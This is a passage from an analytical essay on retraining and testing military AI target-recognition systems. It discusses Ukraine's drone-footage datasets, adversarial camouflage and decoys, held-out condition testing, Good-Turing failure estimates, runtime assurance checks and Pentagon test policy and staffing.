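In January 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that allies would be able to train software on the data, which he called one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations (The Decoder, *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*). The platform opened in March, and Britain became the first foreign partner in August. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies will be able to use five million frames. Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine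 conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

The frames are a small part of the footage. At 25 frames a second, five million of them would make only about 56 hours of continuous video. A small sample may be enough, since labelling every near-identical frame would be wasteful, but the choice of which frames to label determines how varied the training data are.

The British companies will train their models inside the platform, and the data will stay there. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* says the datasets are constantly updated, so a developer can retrain as equipment changes. Keeping the data there protects secrets, but it may make some precautions harder. A company that wants to replay its own older images during retraining would presumably have to bring them into the platform. And if outsiders can't inspect the images freely, they may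 miss problems, such as most of the tanks standing on the same kind of ground.

Ukraine's ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. This seems to conflict with Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting captures less than half, because the rest are camouflaged. But the two figures could have different denominators. If there are 100 vehicles, and people and software together find 60 of them, 42 of which the software identified, then the software identified 70% of the known targets but only 42% of all the vehicles. The 40 vehicles that were never found are missing from the count of known targets, and they can't be labelled for training.

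CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Most of that gain comes from drones no longer needing a constant radio link or a skilled pilot, so the figure doesn't measure how often the software identifies vehicles correctly. The report also says that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and that the models need continuous updates with real data as the enemy refines its methods of evasion.

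### What a delay costs

Suppose that the enemy's vehicles change their appearance every 60 days and that a retrained model arrives 21 days after each change. The recogniser is then out of date for 21 days in every 60, or 35% of the time. If T is the time between changes and d is the delay, the share is d / T as long as d is shorter than T. The average accuracy over a full cycle is

(1 − d/T) · A_current + (d/T) · A_outdated.

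If a model is current 65% of the time, with 80% accuracy, and outdated the other 35%, with 30% accuracy, its average accuracy is 62.5%. A test right after each retraining would show 80%.

| Days between changes | 1-day delay | 7-day delay | 21-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 12% | 35% |
| 30 | 3% | 23% | 70% |
| 14 | 7% | 50% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of time the recogniser is out of date. In the last cell, the vehicles' appearance has changed again before each new model arrives, so the recogniser is always out of date. Real changes vary more in timing and extent. If they came at random, an average of 60 days apart, the recogniser would be out of date about 30% of the time. If only a fifth of the vehicles changed each time, average accuracy would be 76.5%, because the outdated model would still correctly identify most of the unchanged vehicles.

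Training is usually a small part of the delay. The 21 days might consist of 5 to notice the failure, 6 to collect images, 4 to label them, 1 to train, 3 to test and 2 to install the new model. Doubling the speed of training would save half a day and lower the outdated share from 35% to 34%. This may be why Maven's algorithms could be retrained overnight while the recovery as a whole "took time". Labelling 10,000 images at one minute each would take 20 people about a day. If each image showed several vehicles and took five minutes to label, the work would take them more than five days.

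Skipping the three days of testing would raise average accuracy from 62.5% to 65% if retraining did no damage. But retraining can make a network worse at what it already does well, and an unnoticed loss of four points in the new model would cancel the gain.

Installation gets harder as the number of drones grows. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, compared with 0.5% before. Breaking Defense put that half at about a million drones. If a drone waits 30 days in a crate and no one updates its model before launch, the delay in the example grows from 21 days to 51, and the recogniser is out of date 85% of the time.

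The US Army is working to adapt its target recognition systems faster. ExecutiveGov reported in October 2026 that the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, had tested its aided target recognition (AiTR) with an operational unit and used soldiers' feedback to adapt it for new drone missions. Grace Hummel, an engineer at the centre, said the trials show "what works for rapid AiTR adaptation". The Army trains the models on images from a range of environments to help them find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions.

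ExecutiveGov's account doesn't give the accuracy before or after the adaptation, the number of images or the turnaround time. With those figures, a reader could place the Army in the table above. The Army's next step is a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground, in the Arizona desert. Good results there would be weak evidence that the system works in forest or snow.

### Why an enemy is unlike the weather

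An enemy that notices a recogniser's weakness can exploit it everywhere, whereas snow is equally common whether or not the recogniser handles it well. Suppose a recogniser is right about 90% of vehicles with their usual appearance and 40% of vehicles with an unusual one, which made up 5% of past images. Its average accuracy on those images is 87.5%. If weather caused the unusual appearance, that average would be a reasonable forecast for next year. But if the enemy gives every vehicle the unusual appearance, accuracy falls to 40%, even though the recogniser hasn't changed.

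For weather, then, developers can try to maximise

average over conditions c of A(c),

where A(c) is the accuracy in condition c. Against an enemy, they need to worry about

minimum over affordable appearances c of A(c).

Targeted retraining improves a system's performance in the conditions where it does worst, but the enemy can then exploit whichever conditions are now its worst. Past failures are therefore a poor sample of future ones. Records of errors in snow will be useful next winter because the snow will be much the same, but records of errors on one kind of camouflage are useful only while the enemy keeps using it, and the enemy has a reason to change it once retraining succeeds.

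The enemy can also time its changes to follow each retrained model. In the earlier example, it changed its vehicles every 60 days whatever the developers did. If it instead changed them one day after each retrained model arrived, the model would be out of date for 21 of every 22 days, or 95% of the time. To do this, the enemy would have to know when each new model had arrived and change its vehicles almost 17 times a year instead of six.

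Both conditions are hard to meet, which people tend to overlook when they assume an all-knowing enemy. The enemy usually sees only which vehicles the other side attacks, and those attacks depend on human decisions, ammunition and luck as well as on the recognition system. Suppose a new appearance lowers the share of vehicles hit from 60% to 40%. The enemy would need to observe roughly 100 vehicles with each appearance to detect even that large a difference reliably. Its own cycle of collecting data and drawing conclusions is therefore slow too.

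An enemy can also interfere with the training data. In Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn’t swept the military*, Tom Stefanick writes that internet users supply their data more or less willingly, while military opponents try to prevent collection or feed the other side wrong data. In peacetime an opponent can do this simply by not showing new equipment, so even the large collection of data on Chinese ships may lack whatever China would change in a war.

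If labellers mistake every decoy of one type for a real launcher, the network will learn their mistake, and a test set labelled by the same people won't reveal it. Someone has to find out later which objects were real and tell the labellers.

If decoys and launchers look exactly alike to a sensor, no amount of training on its images can separate them, even with perfect labels. With three decoys for each launcher, a report of "launcher" is right 25% of the time. The recogniser could at least report 25% confidence, but it would need to know the proportion of decoys, which the enemy can change. To do better, an analyst needs other information, such as where the object was yesterday. Most decoys are imperfect copies, though, and training on examples of them may help a good deal.

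### Training on known deceptions

It is much less clear whether such training also helps against new deceptions. CSIS's report on Ukraine says that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but that the models need constant updates to remain accurate. Resilience Media reports that developers can now use Ukraine's data to train models on a real Russian "turtle tank", a tank inside an improvised metal shell, or on a camouflaged launcher for Lancet drones. Training on these examples should help models recognize other turtle tanks, but it may not help with the next modification. Armed forces don't appear to have published a test of whether it does.

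The best evidence comes from civilian photographs that researchers altered digitally to cause errors. In 2019, Daniel Kang and colleagues trained networks to resist one type of alteration at a time and tested them against 32 attacks of five types. Training against one type did not always protect networks against the others, and sometimes made them more vulnerable. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Max Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues and first published in 2019, later extended this work with 18 new attacks that defenders had not trained against. The usual measures of robustness did not reflect how well networks resisted these attacks, although some training methods improved their resistance.

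Other results are more encouraging. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi (2021) trained networks against any change that an estimate of human perception rated as small, rather than against a particular kind of attack. They then tested the networks on five attacks that were not used in training, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. Their networks were right more than twice as often as the next best. Broad training can therefore protect against some deceptions that nobody listed, provided they fit the developers' general description, in this case changes that people would barely notice.

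A metal shell around a tank is far outside that description. The experiments are harsher than war because the attacker could use the network itself to calculate its changes, but milder because most of the changes were slight and left the object recognisable. They give no percentage that an army could apply to its own recogniser, but they suggest that it should train on many kinds of disguise, as Mintun and colleagues' results also suggest for weather. They also suggest that an army should not assume a high score on last year's decoys will hold for this year's.

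### What fast retraining costs the enemy

Supporters of rapid retraining can accept all this and still argue that it is worth the effort because it shortens the time each enemy change works. Crews need time to fit new covers or armour, which may slow a vehicle or limit what its crew can see, and someone has to build and transport decoys. If retraining makes a change stop working after one week instead of three, the enemy gets much less benefit from the same effort.

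Suppose the enemy loses two vehicles a day to an up-to-date recogniser and one a day to an outdated one, and that changing the whole fleet's appearance costs as much as ten vehicles. If retraining takes 21 days, each change saves the enemy 21 vehicles and is well worth making. Cutting the delay to seven days reduces the saving to seven vehicles, so a sensible enemy would leave its fleet as it is. The recogniser would then stay up to date, even though no single fix was permanent. This advantage would disappear if the enemy could later return to an old disguise cheaply, so developers should keep images of past disguises in the training data.

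The argument depends on costs that nobody outside the two armies can check. If a change costs the enemy as much as two vehicles, the enemy still gains from it when retraining takes seven days, and retraining would have to take less than two days to remove the incentive. For the defender, Maven's cloud computing for Ukraine cost $1 million a month, according to The Economist's review. That is less than the price of a modern tank, but it excludes satellites, labellers and the analysts who check the results.

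An enemy would make some changes to its vehicles however quickly recognisers were retrained. Russian crews built turtle tanks mainly to survive explosives dropped or flown into them by drones, and the new outline was a side effect. Fast retraining can't deter changes made for protection, but it can shorten how long a recogniser fails to recognise the altered tanks.

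## Testing whether a fix reaches new conditions

An army that retrains its recogniser every few weeks has to decide each time whether the new version is better. If retraining raises accuracy in snow from 30% to 80%, as in the earlier example, the developers still need other tests to find out whether the recogniser has also improved in fog, dust and places they never photographed.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

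Before retraining, the developers should divide the conditions they have images of into three groups. They might train on clear weather and snow, use rain to choose settings such as the size of the training steps, and hold back the images of fog and dust until the end. After retraining, they should run the old and new versions on the same images, including snow from other places and days, the conditions the old version already handled, and the conditions they held back.

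| New snow images | Old conditions | Sealed conditions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | no change | no change | the network memorised the snow images it trained on |
| better | no change | no change | a repair |
| better | worse | no change | a repair that caused forgetting |
| better | no change | better | a repair that carried over |
| better | no change | worse | a repair that relies on something peculiar to the new images |

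If accuracy in fog improves after training on snow images, that doesn't prove the snow images caused it, because extra training of any kind can help. Developers can check by retraining a second copy of the old version for just as long, on an equal number of extra clear-weather images. If accuracy in fog rises from 50% to 58% with the snow images and to 55% with the clear-weather ones, only three of the eight points come from the snow images.

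Using the same images for both versions also makes small losses easier to detect. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 clear-weather images, the new version gets 30 wrong that the old one got right, and 12 right that the old one got wrong, a net loss of 1.8 percentage points. If the versions were equally good, the 42 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. If the developers had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 images, a gap of 1.8 points could easily have been due to chance.

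The sealed conditions must play no part in any choice the developers make. For example, 20 versions of a network might each classify 60% of fog images correctly. On a test of 100 images, their scores would typically vary by about five points either way, and the best would score around 69% if their errors were independent. Developers who picked that version and reported its score would overstate its accuracy by about nine points. Versions of the same network make many of the same errors, so the real bias is smaller, but still in the developers' favour.

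Civilian evidence suggests that repeated use of a test set does less harm than this example implies. Researchers had tuned their networks against the ImageNet test set for years when Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new one by following the original procedure, as described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new set, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than overuse. But the original test set had 50,000 photographs, and a handful of sealed conditions offers less protection. Once developers train on a condition that the recogniser failed on, they need a new sealed condition to replace it.

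### Why a random split misleads

Most developers test on images chosen at random from the collection they train on. Suppose that a collection has five nearly identical images of each parked vehicle, and that developers randomly assign 70% of all images to training. A test image lacks a near-copy in the training set only if the other four all landed in the test set, and the chance of that is about

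0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.8%.

More than 99% of the test images therefore have a near-copy in training. A program that looked up the most similar stored image could score 99% and still be useless for a vehicle parked anywhere else. Shaya kept to the published splits of ATRNet-STAR because images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, but even the published standard test is a random split.

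The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the training collection for testing, and tells testers to verify that the two portions are statistically similar. This is sound advice for estimating accuracy in familiar conditions but bad advice for learning about new ones, because the more alike the portions are, the less the test can reveal about new conditions. But elsewhere it warns that if test and training data are too similar, the results may not apply to conditions the system will meet but never trained on.

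The department also warns that if the test data are too different from the training data, the recogniser may fail without the testers learning anything useful, as a tank recogniser would if they showed it only ships. Measures of how much two sets of images differ, including the combinatorial coverage that Lanus and colleagues developed, are still research topics. The department expects that, until later trials produce results, testers will rely on expert opinion to judge whether the data match the expected operating environment.

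Developers could test whether a fix reaches new conditions by making a small change to k-fold cross-validation. In this standard method, they divide their images into k parts, normally at random, then train on all but one part, test on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If each part is a whole condition instead, every round tests the recogniser on a condition it wasn't trained on. With ATRNet-STAR, developers could run five rounds, each time training on four scenes and testing on the fifth. The results would be rough, because there would be only five of them and, according to Shaya's breakdown, only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in the woodland and bare-soil scenes.

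### Counting conditions instead of images

A test on 10,000 images sounds thorough, but its value depends on how many conditions they come from. Images from one snowfall tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which here is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from differences between conditions. If C conditions supply m images each, the test is about as precise as one with

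n_eff = C·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent images. Take a recogniser that averages 80% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 18 points between conditions. Then ρ is 0.18² / (0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.2.

| Conditions | Images of each | Total images | Equivalent number of independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 481 |

Suppose a fix is tested on 10,000 images taken under ten conditions. Using ten times as many images from the same conditions would add almost no information about whether the fix reaches new ones, while spreading the original 10,000 over 100 conditions would make the test almost ten times as informative.

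Testers therefore need to count conditions. They might decide in advance that the recogniser passes in a condition if it is right on at least 80 of 100 images. Let q be the share of all conditions in which it would fail. If the testers draw n conditions at random, the chance that it passes in every one is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose the recogniser passes in all ten conditions tested. To find the largest plausible value of q, the share of conditions in which it fails, set (1 − q)¹⁰ equal to 5%, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26. A recogniser that fails in 26% of conditions would pass all ten tests only one time in twenty. Ten passes therefore rule out a failure rate above 26% at 95% confidence, but the recogniser could still fail in a quarter of all conditions.

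Testers need passes in 59 conditions to bring the figure below 5%, because 0.95ⁿ falls below 0.05 only when n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

| Conditions passed, with no failures | Share of conditions that could still defeat the recogniser |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the recogniser fails in one condition, the testers need 93 conditions instead of 59 to support the same 5% claim. The main expense is collecting images in that many different places or kinds of weather, rather than the number of images. At 100 per condition, 59 conditions need 5,900 labelled images, fewer than the 10,000 that training one Maven algorithm might take.

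Showing that a fix carries over takes far fewer conditions. If retraining on snow made no difference elsewhere, each sealed condition would be about as likely to get better as worse, and at least nine out of ten would improve only about 1% of the time. A test of ten conditions can therefore be good evidence that a fix helps in new conditions but still leave much doubt about how many remain dangerous.

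All these figures assume that testers draw the conditions at random from those the recogniser will face. Ten test ranges in the same desert aren't a random sample, and neither are ten conditions chosen because images of them already exist. Drawing at random from a written list is better, but any condition missing from the list goes untested. Testers could instead pick random dates and random map squares in the expected area of operations, put their own vehicles there on those dates, and photograph them in whatever conditions they find, including mud, power lines and smoke.

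The assumption does not hold at all against an enemy, because the enemy chooses the conditions. The 59 passes are then evidence only of how the recogniser handles weather and terrain, so testers need a separate trial in which a team tries to defeat it.

### How many causes of failure remain

A force with a system already in use can also learn from its failures. Suppose that its engineers have logged 200 and worked out the cause of each, such as snow on the roof or a missing turret. Thirty of the failures have a cause that appears only once in the log. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will have a cause not yet in the log:

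n₁ / n = 30 / 200 = 15%,

where n is the number of failures and n₁ is the number whose cause appears once.

This works because 30 of the 200 failures in the log have a cause that no other failure shares. Each of these would have had a new cause if it had come last, so the next failure should have a new cause about 15% of the time. The estimate is rough at this sample size. If another 15 causes appear exactly twice, the 95% range runs from about 8% to 22%.

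The estimate also sets a limit on what repair can achieve. If the recogniser fails on 10% of images and the engineers perfectly fix every cause in the log, it will still fail on about 1.5% from causes nobody has seen, unless the fixes also work on those causes.

The estimate is meaningful only if engineers log failures honestly. If they file "wet snow" and "dry snow" separately rather than together under "weather", more causes will appear only once and the estimate will be higher. The log also omits targets that nobody noticed, so the estimate covers only failures that people can discover.

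Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, described the worst case in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Developers of such cars often drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. Koopman argued that this can't make a car safe enough if there are a very large number of rare surprises. With 1,000 equally rare causes of failure, fixing 100 removes only a tenth of the failures, and fixing the next 100 takes as much work to remove the same number.

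Fixing failures one by one works much better if a few causes dominate. Suppose there are 1,000 causes, and the second most common produces half as many failures as the most common, the third produces a third as many, and so on. Fixing the 100 most common causes removes 69% of failures. The first 24 fixes halve the failure rate, but halving it again takes another 130.

The Good-Turing estimate can help a force tell which situation it is in. With 1,000 equally rare causes, a log of 200 failures would contain about 164 whose cause appears only once, so 82% of the next failures would have causes not yet in the log. In the uneven case, the log would contain about 82 such failures, so the share would be 41%. The 15% in the example would be good news, because most failures would come from causes the engineers already know.

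No armed force appears to have published a failure log sorted by cause. Evidence from elsewhere mostly suggests that a few causes are common and a great many are rare. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on faults in several of IBM's large software products. Roughly a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Only about 2% would appear more than once in 50 years, and these mattered most to customers. Fixing these common faults was clearly worthwhile, but finding and fixing the rest one at a time was nearly hopeless.

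Image collections have long tails too. In *The Devil is in the Tails* (2017), Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona studied bird photographs in which a few species appeared often and most appeared rarely. Their network was excellent on the common species, but its accuracy fell steeply as the number of training photographs decreased, and training on common species barely helped it recognize rare ones. The pavement robots that Suomela and colleagues tested also showed signs of a long tail. Their failures fell by only about 15% with each doubling of the number of training places, much more slowly than one would expect if a few causes explained most of them.

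These systems differ too much from military recognisers for us to estimate a percentage from them, but they suggest that a buyer should expect large gains from the first repairs and progressively smaller ones after that. A vendor's early progress is therefore a poor basis for predicting when the failures will stop.

### When the recogniser should not answer

If some conditions will always be missing from training, the recogniser needs a way to avoid guessing when it meets them. The Department of Defense guidebook describes one such arrangement, called runtime assurance. A separate program checks each input while the system is running and decides whether to rely on the main model. If not, it hands the task to a simpler but more dependable model, or to a person. The program might check whether the image lies outside the range of the training data, whether the output is unlike any seen in training,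 or whether a tiny change to the image would change the answer.

The simplest check sends an analyst every answer for which the recogniser's confidence falls below a set threshold. This works well on familiar images. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed in 2017 that a network could keep its error on ImageNet to 2%, with 99.9% certainty, by answering for only almost 60% of the photographs. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. The guarantee holds only if later images come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. In Simpson's account, the recogniser's confidence scores stayed high when the sensor changed, so a threshold would have let most of its errors through.

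Other checks measure how unusual an image is. Researchers often score them by how often they rate a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5*, which Jingyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, compares many of these checks on everyday photographs. For a standard network trained on ImageNet, a simple check based on the network's confidence scored about 85% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training classes and 76% when they were similar. Some newer checks exceeded 90% on the very different images, but the improvement on the similar ones was only a few points.

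Those similar images are closer to what an army would face, since it is more likely to encounter an unknown launcher among known ones than a photograph of a flower. Suppose a check flags 60% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and 10% of images are unfamiliar. Out of 1,000 images, the check sends the analyst 60 unfamiliar and 45 familiar ones, and misses 40 unfamiliar ones. If only 1% of images are unfamiliar, just six of the about 56 flagged images are unfamiliar, and the analyst may soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

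Checks can also fail unpredictably. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models to estimate how probable an image is, which should reveal unusual ones. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than images like those they had trained on. The same year, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues corrected networks' confidence on familiar images, then gradually distorted the test images. The correction became less reliable as the distortion grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best, but the confidence of those averaged predictions also became less reliable.

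A deeper difficulty is that the recogniser can be right about an unfamiliar image. If training on snow has also improved recognition in fog, a check that rejects every fog image throws that benefit away. Zhang and colleagues found that the methods did considerably worse when they had to accept familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions and reject only unfamiliar objects. A check may also accept images that the recogniser gets wrong. For example, it may accept a tank on grass because tanks and grass were both common in its training data, even though the recogniser has learned to treat grass as a sign of a truck.

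Recorded data about how the sensor took the image avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on what the network has learned. Shaya, for example, proposes sending radar images to an analyst when their depression angle is far from those of the library images. He hasn't tested this, but his figures allow a rough estimate of how it would perform in his hardest case, where ten of 40 types had no library images at 60 degrees.

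If the rule checked only the type the network named, it would miss the 89.5% of images of those ten types that the network mistook for one of the other 30. It would flag the remaining 10.5%, most of which the network had identified correctly. Checking all 40 types would catch every error of this kind, but it would also send every image taken at 60 degrees to the analyst, because ten types have no images at that angle. As a compromise, the rule could check only the few types the network ranks highest. Whether that would catch enough errors depends on how often the true type is among them, which Shaya didn't report.

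Angle is also only one condition. A radar records its own angle and wavelength but not whether a vehicle is under a net. An army could add the date, location and weather report to the check, but it would still need to test the image itself for conditions that nobody records.

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, adding a check creates more to test. Testers have to verify that the check detects in real time when the main model is unreliable, that the system switches to the backup in time, and that the backup is good enough in those cases. If the backup is a person, fatigue, attention and response time matter. A force should also test the check on sealed conditions, because developers can tune it to familiar kinds of unusual input as easily as they can tune a recogniser to familiar images.

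### What the Pentagon requires after retraining

The strictest US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024. It covers operational testing, which establishes whether a system works in realistic use. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see, and it must include examples unlike the training data. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, and identify the testing, regression checks (for things that used to work and no longer do) and validation needed each time. Programme managers must decide which events after fielding will trigger new tests, and testers must support ways to detect drift in the data and return to an earlier version.

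This comes close to the design described above, but the manual sets no minimum number of conditions and no pass mark for unfamiliar ones. Its ban on overlap between the independent test data and the training data applies only to individual examples, so two frames of the same parked tank could be split between the two sets. Plans must describe how well each dataset covers the expected operating conditions. A tester could therefore insist on holding out whole conditions, but could also comply without doing so.

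The guidebook of February 2025 gives advice on earlier testing, during development. The Department of Defense writes in it that after a deliberate change to a fielded model, the data and the revised model "may also need to undergo" verification, validation and accreditation again, depending on the change. So retraining doesn't automatically require a full new test. The department writes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" because no theory predicts how such a model behaves between the points that testers have tried. It advises placing test points more densely than usual, keeping test teams in place after fielding, and saving all test data. A later guide, the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), lists continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance among its methods.

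Allied documents are less specific. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing AI, but the published summary contains no rule on when to retest a changed model.

The Pentagon probably doesn't have enough people to apply its own rules. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A new board can also waive testing requirements that aren't in statute, which presumably include much of the manual. The commentary is mainly about general-purpose models, but it also says the department has no independent way to measure whether Maven has improved since the 60% reported in 2024.

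Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined the department's responsible-AI programme in October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI, and the auditors looked at some of these, including automatic target recognition. Of the officials they surveyed from ten projects, three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles. Ten projects are too few to represent the several hundred others, and some were at an early stage. Still, an office that doesn't monitor its recogniser can't keep the failure log required for a Good-Turing estimate, and may not notice that retraining is due.

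Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The problem extends beyond AI. Another GAO review, described in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, looked at weapons testing in general and found that the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely lack leading companies' practices, such as testing in repeated rounds.

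Hegseth argues that the US has more to fear from developing military AI too slowly than from systems that don't behave exactly as intended, KJZZ reports. He has a point about recognisers, because an outdated model keeps making errors while its replacement waits for approval. But a force can compare the old and new versions on stored images within hours of retraining, which is enough to catch most forgetting. Visiting 59 new conditions takes months, so a force could do that once or twice a year while routine updates continue.
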